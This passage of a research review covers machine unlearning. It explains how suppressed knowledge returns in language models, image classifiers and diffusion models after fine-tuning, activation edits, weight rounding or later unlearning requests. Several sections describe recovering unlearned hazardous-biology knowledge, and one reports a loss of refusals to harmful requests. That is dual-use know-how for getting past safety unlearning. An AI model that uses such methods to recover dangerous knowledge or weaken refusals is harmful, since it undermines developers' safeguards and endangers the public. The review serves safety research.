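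In both cases the later data came from the forget set, so these results show that fine-tuning on part of an unlearned body of text can bring back the rest. Hu and colleagues also tried data from outside the forget set. They had a model memorise passages from one of the novels and then unlearn them. After fine-tuning on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4, the model could again complete sentences from the book. For a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they fine-tuned on general background paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that the paragraphs did not answer the test questions. In one example, GPT-4 scored the model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning and 8 again after fine-tuning. The score measures how relevant an answer is to the question, not whether it is correct.

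### How much of the knowledge is still there

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and asking it about the others. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of fact it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many subjects, and a filtered set of questions about hazardous topics. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

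They compared three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure of what came back was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

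with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This figure is the model's accuracy after fine-tuning as a percentage of its original accuracy, not the share of the lost accuracy that returned. Suppose the original model scores 80% and unlearning cuts this to 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 70.4%, so the model has regained 40.4 of the 50 percentage points it lost, or 81%. Even a model that guesses among four options would score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%.

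Even with that correction, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and retraining still restored most of its accuracy on questions about the years of events. For the exam questions, the retraining data covered different subjects from the test, so the model could hardly have worked out the answers from it.

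However, the facts used for retraining all came from the forget set. If unlearning teaches a model a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly, retraining on some of them directly counteracts that tendency. Fine-tuning on a customer's mathematics data would not, so the 88% figure is not an estimate of how much ordinary fine-tuning would restore.

#### The corrected birthday experiment

Deeb and Roger also used facts they had planted, which paired randomly generated names with random birth years. An early version of their paper reported that these facts also came back after unlearning, but some names in that dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays. On the repaired dataset, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU.

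A rate below 35% is close to no recovery. It means an accuracy below 35% even if the original model had answered every question correctly, and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at best 31.2% after the same retraining. So two of the three methods seem to have removed most of this information, or at least made it undetectable by this test.

In another experiment in the same paper, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of them while changing only the second half. The facts must therefore have still been in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays had fallen to 35%, and retraining on part of them quickly brought it back to 83% on the rest. This shows that random facts can return if they are still in the weights, which counts against the explanation that they are easy to remove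 because nothing connects them to the facts in the retraining data. The experiment also shows that the test can detect hidden knowledge.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but this remains a guess because they had only one dataset of planted facts. If they are right, a cheating habit learned in pretraining could return even if a planted one did not.

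### Recovery from the retain set alone

Researchers can retrain a small image classifier from scratch without the forget set, which is impractical for a large language model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, which are divided into ten classes. They then made it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch without those 500.

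Siddiqui and colleagues chose atypical pictures of aeroplanes, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. Accuracy on typical pictures does not measure unlearning, because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not that exact picture was in its training data. The network that had never seen the atypical pictures classified just under 50% of them correctly.

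Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on the 500 pictures to around 50%. When Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the retain set alone, which contained none of those pictures, accuracy on the pictures rose to nearly 100%. The network trained from scratch, which serves as an exact reference model, received the same fine-tuning and stayed at around 50%. This comparison makes the result the cleanest evidence that unlearned material can return without being taught again.

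The methods that failed worked in different ways. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs, while circuit breakers do the same to its internal activations. Random relabelling trains the network on random labels for the unlearned pictures. When the 500 pictures came from all ten classes, many unlearned networks again returned to nearly 100% accuracy on them, although the reference network's accuracy was very low. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network and with other image collections.

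Fine-tuning on pictures the network had never seen had a somewhat weaker effect than fine-tuning on the retain set. A likely reason is that repairing the damage unlearning did to the retained material also moves the weights back towards their values before unlearning, as Fazel and colleagues found in knowledge graphs. The customer in the running example would probably not have the developer's retain set, so fine-tuning on the customer's data might have a weaker effect.

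#### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had not moved the weights far enough. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) between the original and unlearned networks. Networks that had moved only a short distance generally recovered the most unlearned material. Two existing methods that penalise large weights while training on the retain set moved the network further and resisted recovery better.

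They also tested for linear mode connectivity, which describes what lies between two networks. The test builds a series of intermediate networks,

weights(t) = (1 − t) × original weights + t × unlearned weights

and measures accuracy as t goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in the middle, a barrier separates them. There was a barrier between the original network and the one retrained from scratch. There was none between the original and the network that SCRUB had produced, so fine-tuning could move that network back towards the original without passing through a region of poor performance.

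These measurements suggested three remedies. The first adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The second trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current networks to create a barrier between them. The first two resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. The third worked less well; it created a large barrier but moved the weights relatively little, so distance from the original weights predicted resistance better than barrier size did.

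The noise method includes training on the retain set after the noise is added, so any recovery that this training causes can happen before the test begins. The method's success therefore need not conflict with the theorem by Stone and Jupp, in which relearning reverses forgetting caused by noise.

The methods that best resisted the return of unlearned material also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Distance from the original weights helps predict how the usual kinds of unlearning methods will behave, but it cannot prove removal on its own. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. The resulting network would be far from the original by this measure even though none of the material had been removed.

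### Topic or sentence form

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, supported the hypothesis that fine-tuning a language model restores unlearned text when the new data is about the same topic. It reported that text about Harry Potter restored more of a model's unlearned Harry Potter knowledge than general text about wizards and magic did, and that meaningless Latin filler restored the least.

In their study of benign relearning, Yoon and colleagues found that comparison flawed because the datasets differed in size, so one pass through each gave the model different amounts of training. When they trained for the same number of steps on every dataset and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, training on the Latin filler led to about as much recovery as training on text about Harry Potter.

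They attribute the return of unlearned material to sentence form. They trained Llama 2 7B on TOFU's invented authors, then made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One later fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as what genre they wrote in. Another contained questions in the same form as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in...") about authors the model had not unlearned.

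To measure how alike two sentences were, they counted the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer sentence)

The questions in the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

Fine-tuning on data in the same form restored far more. In one set of runs, the model gave the correct name for 20% of the test questions after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. When it was fine-tuned on the questions about the same authors, it gave no correct names, even though many of those questions contained the names it had to produce. A reference model trained without the ten authors also stayed at zero with both kinds of data, so the unlearned model must have retained the names it gave. The percentages are rough because they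 are based on only ten authors' names.

#### Why form matters

Yoon and colleagues found that the questions in the same form had gradients much closer in direction to those of the test questions. They attributed this to unlearning having suppressed the stock opening of each answer, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the name that followed. When they measured the model's loss on the two parts separately, the loss on the opening grew faster as unlearning went on.

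To test whether an unlearned model still stored authors' names, researchers supplied the opening of the answer and let the model continue. It gave the correct name about 90% of the time. The names were still stored, but the model had stopped producing the stock opening that usually led to them. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restored that opening, and the model produced the unlearned names again.

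This suggests how B might return in the cheating example. Suppose the suppression training had mainly taught the model to avoid the style of short answer it had always used when it followed a hint. Mathematics data with short answers in that style could restore the style, and the cheating with it, though nobody has tested this.

To stop unlearned names from returning, the researchers used GPT-4o to reword the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model could not satisfy the unlearning objective by suppressing a single pattern. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, no names came back during fine-tuning. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, the model gave the correct name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never after that. The method also did less damage than ordinary unlearning because it needed fewer steps.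 The average score for the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for ordinary unlearning, although both scores are poor.

The fine-tuning test of this remedy was easier than the original one because the forget set had been reworded while the fine-tuning data stayed the same, which lowered the similarity between them from 0.45 to 0.22. A stricter test would fine-tune on questions that are about other authors but use the new wordings. The result with the supplied opening is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data.

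#### How far the explanation reaches

Sentence form may also explain some of the earlier results. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on other questions about the same authors. These questions came from the forget set and probably shared its phrasing as well as its topic, so the experiment could not separate the effect of phrasing from that of topic.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with knowledge from pretraining, using ten trivia questions about Harry Potter. Fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter had little effect, although the text contained answers to five of the ten. Fine-tuning on similar trivia questions about other fictional worlds raised the model's scores a great deal, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Scores above that level are a reason for caution, because GPT-4o graded how well each response answered the question, and the later data may simply have taught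 the model to answer trivia questions well. The experiment had no reference model to rule that out.

A further test used technical text from a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Fine-tuning on data that kept the sentence patterns of the unlearned text, but replaced the key terms with unrelated words, restored almost everything after about 24 steps. Data that imitated the test questions restored much less. This suggests that recovery depends on similarity to the unlearned text rather than to the test, but there were only five test questions.

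The form of the later data also matters more for some unlearning methods than for others. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know", or to prefer a refusal through DPO, stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But these models also regained the names almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning on data in the same form. Recovery was also faster with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Customers often use LoRA because it is cheap.

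### Encyclopaedia text and mathematics problems

A customer's data will often differ from the unlearned material in both topic and form. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested fine-tuning on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, that had each unlearned hazardous biology by one of three methods. These were RMU; ELM, which trains the model to respond to the forbidden topic with harmless, fluent text; and their own method, K-FADE. Each method had reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to about 30%.

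The RMU and ELM models returned to their original scores after only 200 steps of fine-tuning on Wikitext, with eight text samples per step. K-FADE was the most resistant, but it failed when the fine-tuning data consisted of harmless biology papers. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is robust to fine-tuning.

How much Wikitext restores therefore depends on how the model unlearned. K-FADE raises the loss on the forget set with steps of the form

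new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × gradient of the forget-set loss

where G measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step small in directions that matter to the retain set and large in directions that don't. The retain set here consisted largely of Wikitext. K-FADE had thus put its changes where Wikitext has little influence, and training on Wikitext could do little to undo them. Biology papers depend on other directions. This reading fits the formula by Fazel and colleagues, in which unlearning survives in directions that do not affect the later data, but McKinney and colleagues did not test it.

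It also suggests caution about results with Wikitext in general. RMU usually uses Wikitext as its retain set, so fine-tuning on Wikitext trains the model on the retain set again, which is what restored the unlearned pictures in the image classifiers. An experiment that used Wikitext for fine-tuning but not for unlearning might find less recovery.

McKinney and colleagues propose a repair for developers who keep control of the weights, for example when customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The developer stores the change that unlearning made and adds it again after the customer's training:

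repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Adding the same change again lowered the biology scores again, even in models that had trained on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other methods. However, if unlearning A had pushed the model towards B, repeating the change would push it towards B again. In the earlier example with two weights, B's score would rise from 1.1 to 1.7.

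#### Fine-tuning on mathematics

Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the closest match to what the customer does in the running example. The figures below come from a small, informal test of six versions of Llama 3 8B, each of which unlearned hazardous biology by a different method. All scores are the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

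| Unlearning method | Biology, before mathematics | Biology, after mathematics | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| ILU-NPO, a variant of NPO | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

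After fine-tuning on mathematics data with no biology in it, the RMU model regained 92% of what it had lost on the biology questions. Its general knowledge fell slightly at the same time, so the recovery was not just a general improvement. The model unlearned with gradient difference, however, does seem to have improved generally. Unlearning had damaged it so badly that its general knowledge was at the level of guessing, and fine-tuning on almost anything might have repaired it.

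The model trained to say "I don't know" recovered the least unlearned knowledge, whereas models with similar training recovered the most in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. The two results do not strictly conflict, because they involve different models and different knowledge, but they show that a developer cannot rank unlearning methods by robustness without specifying the later fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on direct answers to questions in the same form as the unlearned ones teaches a model to stop saying "I don't know" to such questions, but fine-tuning on mathematics problems may not.

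#### When a higher score is not recovery

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate the return of knowledge. The usual procedure picks whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to write an answer. Both NPO models in the table produced incoherent text when asked to write freely, so their higher scores may reflect a shift in probabilities more than any usable knowledge.

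The models' written explanations support the warning. Researchers can also raise the biology scores of the two RMU models without fine-tuning, by editing their internal activations. When such an edit changed an answer from wrong to right, the model's explanation supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for its variant. In the rest, the explanation was missing, incoherent or contradicted the chosen option. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

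For comparison, on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the explanation supported the answer in only 60% to 63% of cases. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage done by unlearning, which affected both old and recovered answers. Perhaps two thirds to three quarters of the recovered answers were as good as the model's other correct answers, so much of the recovery is real, although the multiple-choice scores overstate it.

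The same problem could affect measurements of cheating. If researchers recorded only which option the model preferred, a disturbance that made its choices more erratic would sometimes look like following a hint. To help distinguish erratic choices from hint-following, researchers could read the model's reasoning or check whether it moves towards hinted options more than towards other wrong ones.

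### What is left in the network after unlearning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may have taught the model the material that returns. Editing a model's activations while it runs leaves the weights unchanged, so it can show more directly what they still contain.

One such method runs the original and unlearned models on text about the forbidden topic and averages the difference between their activations, which gives a single direction in activation space. The researcher then removes that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it answers questions. In the RMU version of Llama 3 8B, this raised the biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering more than half of what the model had lost, while general knowledge stayed the same. Removing random directions had no significant effect. One direction cannot contain the answers to a long list of biology questions, so the answers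 must still have been in the weights, and RMU had blocked the model from using them. RMU's inventors had acknowledged this possibility.

Unlearning does not hide knowledge by making the model refuse. In the RMU variant, removing the direction that controls refusals cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not improve the model's biology score. Developers therefore cannot assume from a model's refusal behaviour that knowledge hidden by unlearning will return or stay hidden.

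Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe the block as a kind of accidental backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. They argue that unlearning turns the words of the forget set into triggers that send the model's activations to a meaningless region.

Dang and colleagues took a general-knowledge exam and replaced one wrong option in each question with a term common in the forget set. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 23% on average, relative to the original model, for RMU and related methods, and by 43% for NPO and other preference-based methods. If a model had really lost its knowledge of a term, the term's presence should not make it fail an unrelated question. They also tried adding random noise to the model's activations on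 the retain set during unlearning, which made the model less sensitive to these terms and restored about half to two thirds of the lost accuracy. They say clearly that this does not erase the knowledge either.

Most neuron-level evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to read. In the combinatorial interpretability study, fine-tuning moved weights back along the path of the erasure, which is consistent with unlearning being a block that later training removes. But this explanation does not hold for every method or model. In language models, rounding the weights to a lower precision can alone bring back unlearned knowledge, apparently because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding cancels the change. Siddiqui and colleagues found that rounding recovered nothing in their image classifiers, although fine-tuning restored almost everything, so one test can reveal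 surviving knowledge that another misses. The low recovery of the random birthdays suggests that some unlearning may also come close to removing the knowledge.

In some of the six versions of Llama 3 8B, B returned as soon as A was unlearned, before any fine-tuning on mathematics. B here was compliance with harmful requests, which safety training had suppressed. Before unlearning, the model refused 98% of a set of these requests. The version that had learned to say "I don't know" about biology refused none and complied with most, and the RMU version also refused less often than the original. These results don't establish that unlearning itself was responsible, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals and there was no comparison with models that had received the same amount of other training.

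## Return of one unlearned target while another is unlearned

Suppose the developer in the running example makes the model unlearn cheating (B) and then virology (A), and tests it for cheating before any customer trains it. If the cheating has returned, unlearning A is the obvious cause. Several research groups have found returns of this kind, which are the most direct evidence that unlearning one target can bring back another.

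None of these experiments includes separate fine-tuning on a task C, so they test only the effect of A on B. The targets are facts, image classes or single images rather than behaviours, except in work on refusals.

### The sequential protocol

Requests for deletion usually reach a developer one at a time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, designed a test for this situation. They used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and can memorise individual training images. The test has four steps:

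1. Start with a trained model, θ₀, and fix a retain set and an ordered list of K images to delete.
2. Make the model unlearn the first image, which gives θ₁, and check whether θ₁ can still reproduce that image.
3. Continue from θ₁ with the second image, and so on through the list, without using any deleted image again.
4. Test the last model, θ_K, on all K images.

Let sᵢ(θⱼ) be the similarity between image i and what model θⱼ recovers of it, as scored by a tool for detecting copied images. The model counts as having forgotten an image if the score is below 0.7. The main measure is

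final reappearance = (number of images with sᵢ(θᵢ) < 0.7 and sᵢ(θ_K) ≥ 0.7) / (number of images with sᵢ(θᵢ) < 0.7)

In one run with a method called SISS, the model forgot 298 of 300 images immediately after their deletion. By the end of the run, it could again reproduce 29 of those 298, a final reappearance rate of 9.7%.

This measure leaves out images that the model never forgot, but it understates how often images return. The last image on the list cannot count as a return, and images near the end have little time to return. An image can also return and disappear again before the final test. In the same SISS run this happened to another 41 images, so 23.5% of the forgotten images returned at some point.

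### Three hundred deleted faces

Kim and colleagues applied the test to a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity face photographs. They deleted 300 photographs, or 1% of the data. The table gives final reappearance, averaged over three runs, after different numbers of deletions. LASTING is their remedy.

| Method | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
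| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 26.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| SISS | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

ReTrack would have looked safe to a developer who stopped testing after 100 deletions. With EraseDiff, the deleted faces came back even though the model had become much worse at generating faces in general. By the end, EraseDiff scored 135 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 22 for SISS.

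The rates depend heavily on which images are deleted. In single runs with three different sets of 200 photographs, the final reappearance rate ranged from 7.2% to 40.8% for EraseDiff and from 5.5% to 20.5% for SISS. SISS did worse than EraseDiff on one of the sets, so the ranking in the table may not hold for other images.

More thorough unlearning led to more of the forgotten images returning. In a further run, Kim and colleagues gave SISS several times its usual amount of training on each deletion. The average similarity straight after deletion fell from 0.28 to 0.07, but 31.0% of the forgotten images had returned by the end, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary run. The reason is unclear. The extra training may have left the first images less securely forgotten, or it may have disturbed them more by making the later deletions more forceful.

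### Recovery accessibility and LASTING

Kim and colleagues looked for a property that they could measure right after deletion and that would predict which images return. They reasoned that a model might fail to reproduce the exact image but still handle a slightly altered version well.

To measure this, they used the model's denoising loss, L, which is its error when it estimates the noise that someone has added to an image. They searched among images that differ from the target by no more than a small amount at any pixel, and picked the one with the lowest loss. Then

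recovery accessibility = (L(target) − L(easiest neighbour)) / L(target)

with a minimum of zero. If the loss is 0.10 on the target and 0.08 on its easiest neighbour, recovery accessibility is 0.2.

The researchers followed each forgotten image through the next 30 deletions. When they randomly paired an image that later returned with one that stayed forgotten, the returning image had the higher recovery accessibility in 67% to 75% of pairs, depending on the method, compared with 50% expected by chance. Recovery accessibility also correlated with the highest similarity the image later reached, at 0.36 to 0.53. When the researchers controlled for similarity immediately after deletion, the correlation for SISS fell from 0.45 to 0.23, but it changed much less for the other three methods.

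Recovery accessibility is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is too weak to show that any one image will stay forgotten. It also doesn't explain why later deletions would move the model towards the old image rather than further away from it.

LASTING applies the same search during unlearning. At each training step, it finds the easiest neighbour of the target and unlearns that neighbour instead of the target, leaving the rest of the unlearning method unchanged. Adding LASTING to SISS cut the final reappearance rate after 300 deletions from 7.9% to 3.1%, and adding it to another method cut the rate after 200 deletions from 34.2% to 4.5%.

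Reappearance depends on whether the search picks an easy or a hard neighbour. In a run of 200 deletions, the final reappearance rate was 2.5% with the easiest neighbour, 23.7% with a random one and 37.2% with the hardest. LASTING takes almost four times as long as SISS per image, but the extra time cannot explain its success, because SISS did worse when trained for about as long.

The advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. After 30 deletions, 5.9% of the forgotten images had returned with LASTING and 6.9% with ReTrack, though ReTrack left slightly more of the targets forgotten overall.

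### Whole classes in image classifiers

In the diffusion experiments, each deletion also involved training on the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues showed that such training can restore unlearned images by itself, so the earlier images may have returned because of this training rather than the unlearning of later ones. Results from image classifiers help separate the two causes.

In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) call the return of earlier targets "forgetting reversal". They define it as higher accuracy on a forget set after a later unlearning request than immediately after the request to unlearn that set. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and then made it unlearn nine classes in three successive requests of three classes each. The table gives accuracy on test images after the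 first two requests, averaged over three runs.

| Unlearning method | First three classes, after request 1 | The same classes, after request 2 | Retained classes, after request 1 | Retained classes, after request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Boundary shrinking | 12.9% | 45.3% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
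| Training on retained classes only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| SAFER | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 77.8% |

Gradient ascent and boundary shrinking produced the largest returns. Both train only on the data to be forgotten (boundary shrinking gives each of those pictures the most similar wrong label), so training on the retain set cannot have caused these returns. A general improvement in the model did not cause them either, because accuracy on the retained classes hardly changed. Training on the retained classes alone brought nothing back. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that unlearning one target can itself restore another that was unlearned earlier.

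However, gradient ascent had not fully removed the first three classes, since the network still recognised 16.3% of their pictures. A network retrained without those classes recognised none. The same happened with photographs of 100 people's faces, where accuracy on the first three people rose from 36.3% to 92.4% after the second request. A partly suppressed target may be much easier to restore than one the network no longer recognises.

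Park and colleagues suggest that later unlearning moves the boundaries between classes, and that the network's representations of forgotten pictures drift back across them. Already unlearned classes may also gain some of the probability that later unlearning frees up.

Their remedy, SAFER, tries to keep forgotten pictures well away from the boundary. For each picture it considers the margin

margin = raw score of the original class − highest raw score of any other class

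The network predicts the original class only if the margin is positive. SAFER makes the margin negative by training the network to spread its probability over the retained classes. It also keeps the representations within each retained class close together.

SAFER was less successful when the forgotten people did not correspond to classes. In another experiment, researchers made a network that estimated people's age groups from photographs unlearn 20 people at a time. Its accuracy on the first 20 people rose from 71.9% to 76.0% after it unlearned the second 20. That rise is small compared with the variation between runs, but accuracy rose further after the third 20. Accuracy is also harder to interpret here, because a network can often guess the age group of someone it has never seen.

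#### Plasticity collapse

With longer sequences, networks can become worse at forgetting new targets as well as recover old ones. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, attribute both failures to directions in weight space that many unlearning requests share. In a linear model with squared loss, one unlearning step changes the weights as follows:

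new weights = (I + F − λR) × old weights − a term that depends on the labels

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the weights unchanged. F and R measure how strongly each direction affects the model's outputs on the forget and retain sets, and λ is the strength of the retain term. Suppose F exceeds λR by at least ρ along some directions common to every request. Shi and colleagues prove that multiplying n times then enlarges any component of the weights along those directions by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ. If ρ is 0.05, 60 requests would enlarge it by a factor of almost 19.

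A network that still works must have avoided this growth. It might stop changing along the shared directions, so that it can no longer forget new targets well, or later updates might cancel earlier ones, which would partly undo the earlier forgetting. The proof covers the growth but does not show that cancellation brings back a particular target.

The researchers tested five unlearning methods on a network trained to classify small photographs from Tiny-ImageNet. When they removed classes one after another, earlier classes returned with random labelling, SalUn and MUNBa. SalUn is random labelling restricted to the most relevant weights, and MUNBa uses a compromise between the forget and retain gradients. With SalUn, most of the classes between the 35th and the 60th returned, although the network had forgotten them well when they were removed. The detailed record of which classes returned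 comes from a single run.

Two measurements fit the theory. Around the classes that returned, successive updates alternated in sign along the main shared direction, as cancellation would require. The updates that had removed those classes were also unusually small. But the small updates also support a simpler explanation, that these classes may have returned because the weights had not moved far enough, as in the experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues.

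Random labels could also cause an unlearned class to return. Unless the procedure excludes classes already unlearned, it will assign them to some pictures in a later forget set, which trains the network to use those labels again. SAFER avoids this by using only retained classes as labels. Shi and colleagues propose using their measurements to detect a coming collapse but did not test a remedy.

### Conflicting weight changes

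In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation for why unlearned targets return in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They suggest that different unlearning requests change the same weight in opposite directions, so a later request can undo part of an earlier one's effect.

For each class to be forgotten, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on that class, recorded how every weight changed, and reversed the sign of each change. The result is called a task vector. Adding it to the original weights should weaken the model's knowledge of that class. After several unlearning requests, the developer has several vectors to combine.

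CATA keeps only the largest entries in each vector. For each weight, it then adds up the entries from all the vectors and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three requests would change a weight by −3, −1 and +2, the total is negative, so CATA averages −3 and −1 and changes the weight by −2. A plain average would change it by only −0.67.

Lin and colleagues removed five classes one after another. The original model recognised 64% of the pictures in the first class. With plain averaging, this fell to 0% after the first removal but rose to 16% after the fifth. With CATA, it stayed at 0%, but accuracy on the retained classes was about three percentage points lower than with plain averaging.

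This comparison doesn't establish that conflict caused the return. Plain averaging applies the first vector at full strength after one request but at only a fifth of its strength after five, so the first class might return even if no two vectors conflicted. CATA reduces this dilution as well as the conflict, because it ignores vectors that leave a given weight unchanged. The procedure also starts again from the original model at every request, so no model that had unlearned the first class was trained further. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how further training would affect such a model.

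One apparent recovery in the same study was almost certainly an artefact. With a method called LIP, accuracy on the first class rose from 0% to 74% by the fifth request, while accuracy on the retained classes fell to 0.01%. The model had probably begun to label almost every picture as the first class.

### Earlier unlearned books

The evidence of return is weaker for language models. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten out-of-copyright books. They made the Llama model unlearn all ten, one at a time, and the Mistral model the first six. To test a book, they gave the model 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from it and measured how much the model's continuation overlapped with the book's next 100.

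Overlap with earlier books sometimes rose as the models unlearned later ones. With NPO, the Llama model's score for the fourth book rose over later unlearning requests, and its score for the first book rose at the ninth request. The Mistral model's score for an earlier book rose steadily. The researchers report some re-emergence with every unlearning method they tested, including their own, SSU. SSU fine-tunes the model on a book, along with mismatched passages from it, and then subtracts the resulting weight changes, which it restricts to the weights most relevant to the book.

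Dou and colleagues explain the return as a side effect of fine-tuning on unrelated data, since each later book has nothing to do with the earlier ones. On this account, the later book acts more like C than like A, and training on it might have had the same effect whether the aim was to learn the book or to unlearn it. An experiment could check this by training one copy of the model to unlearn the later book and another to learn it.

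The rises are also hard to interpret. NPO had barely lowered the Mistral model's scores, so there was little forgetting to reverse. After unlearning with SSU or gradient difference, the Llama model scored higher than before even on books that were not unlearning targets, so some of the increase for the unlearned books may reflect a general change in how the model continues a story. In two further runs with variants of SSU, overlap with earlier unlearned books stayed between 0.14 and 0.16, close to the 0.14 for other books.

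### When forgotten text stayed forgotten

An earlier study found no return of unlearned passages. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They chose 128 memorised 200-token passages and unlearned them in four chunks of 32.

They continued unlearning each chunk until two averages fell to the levels for text the model had never seen. The first was how often the model's most likely next token was correct. The second was how much of the rest of a passage the model reproduced, in runs of ten tokens, when given the beginning. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these levels were 33.3% and 5.7%.

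Chunks that the models had forgotten stayed forgotten while the models unlearned the others. The later chunks also took much less training to unlearn than the first. Unlearning the 128 passages in chunks did far less damage to the models' general abilities than unlearning them all at once.

The number of requests may explain part of the difference from the other studies. Only three more chunks followed the first, whereas 299 more photographs followed the first in the diffusion experiments. Final reappearance with SISS was also low after 50 deletions. But the number of requests cannot be the whole explanation, because the classes in Park and colleagues' experiment returned after a single further request.

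The lack of a retain set in Jang and colleagues' experiments doesn't explain the difference either. It meant that no ordinary training moved the weights back towards their old values, but gradient ascent without a retain set produced the largest returns in the CIFAR-100 classifier.

Gradient alignment may matter more. If unlearning one chunk makes the next easier to unlearn, the gradients of the two chunks probably point in similar directions. By the first-order rule, gradient ascent on the second chunk would then suppress the first further. Classes compete as labels for the same picture, so unlearning one can favour another. Memorised passages don't compete as answers to the same prompt, so unlearning one wouldn't have this effect.

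The studies also suppressed their targets to different degrees. Jang and colleagues unlearned every chunk until the model treated it like unseen text, while gradient ascent left the classifier well above the level of a retrained network. However, the extended SISS runs show that more thorough unlearning does not always last longer, so the effect of thoroughness probably depends on the method and the kind of target.

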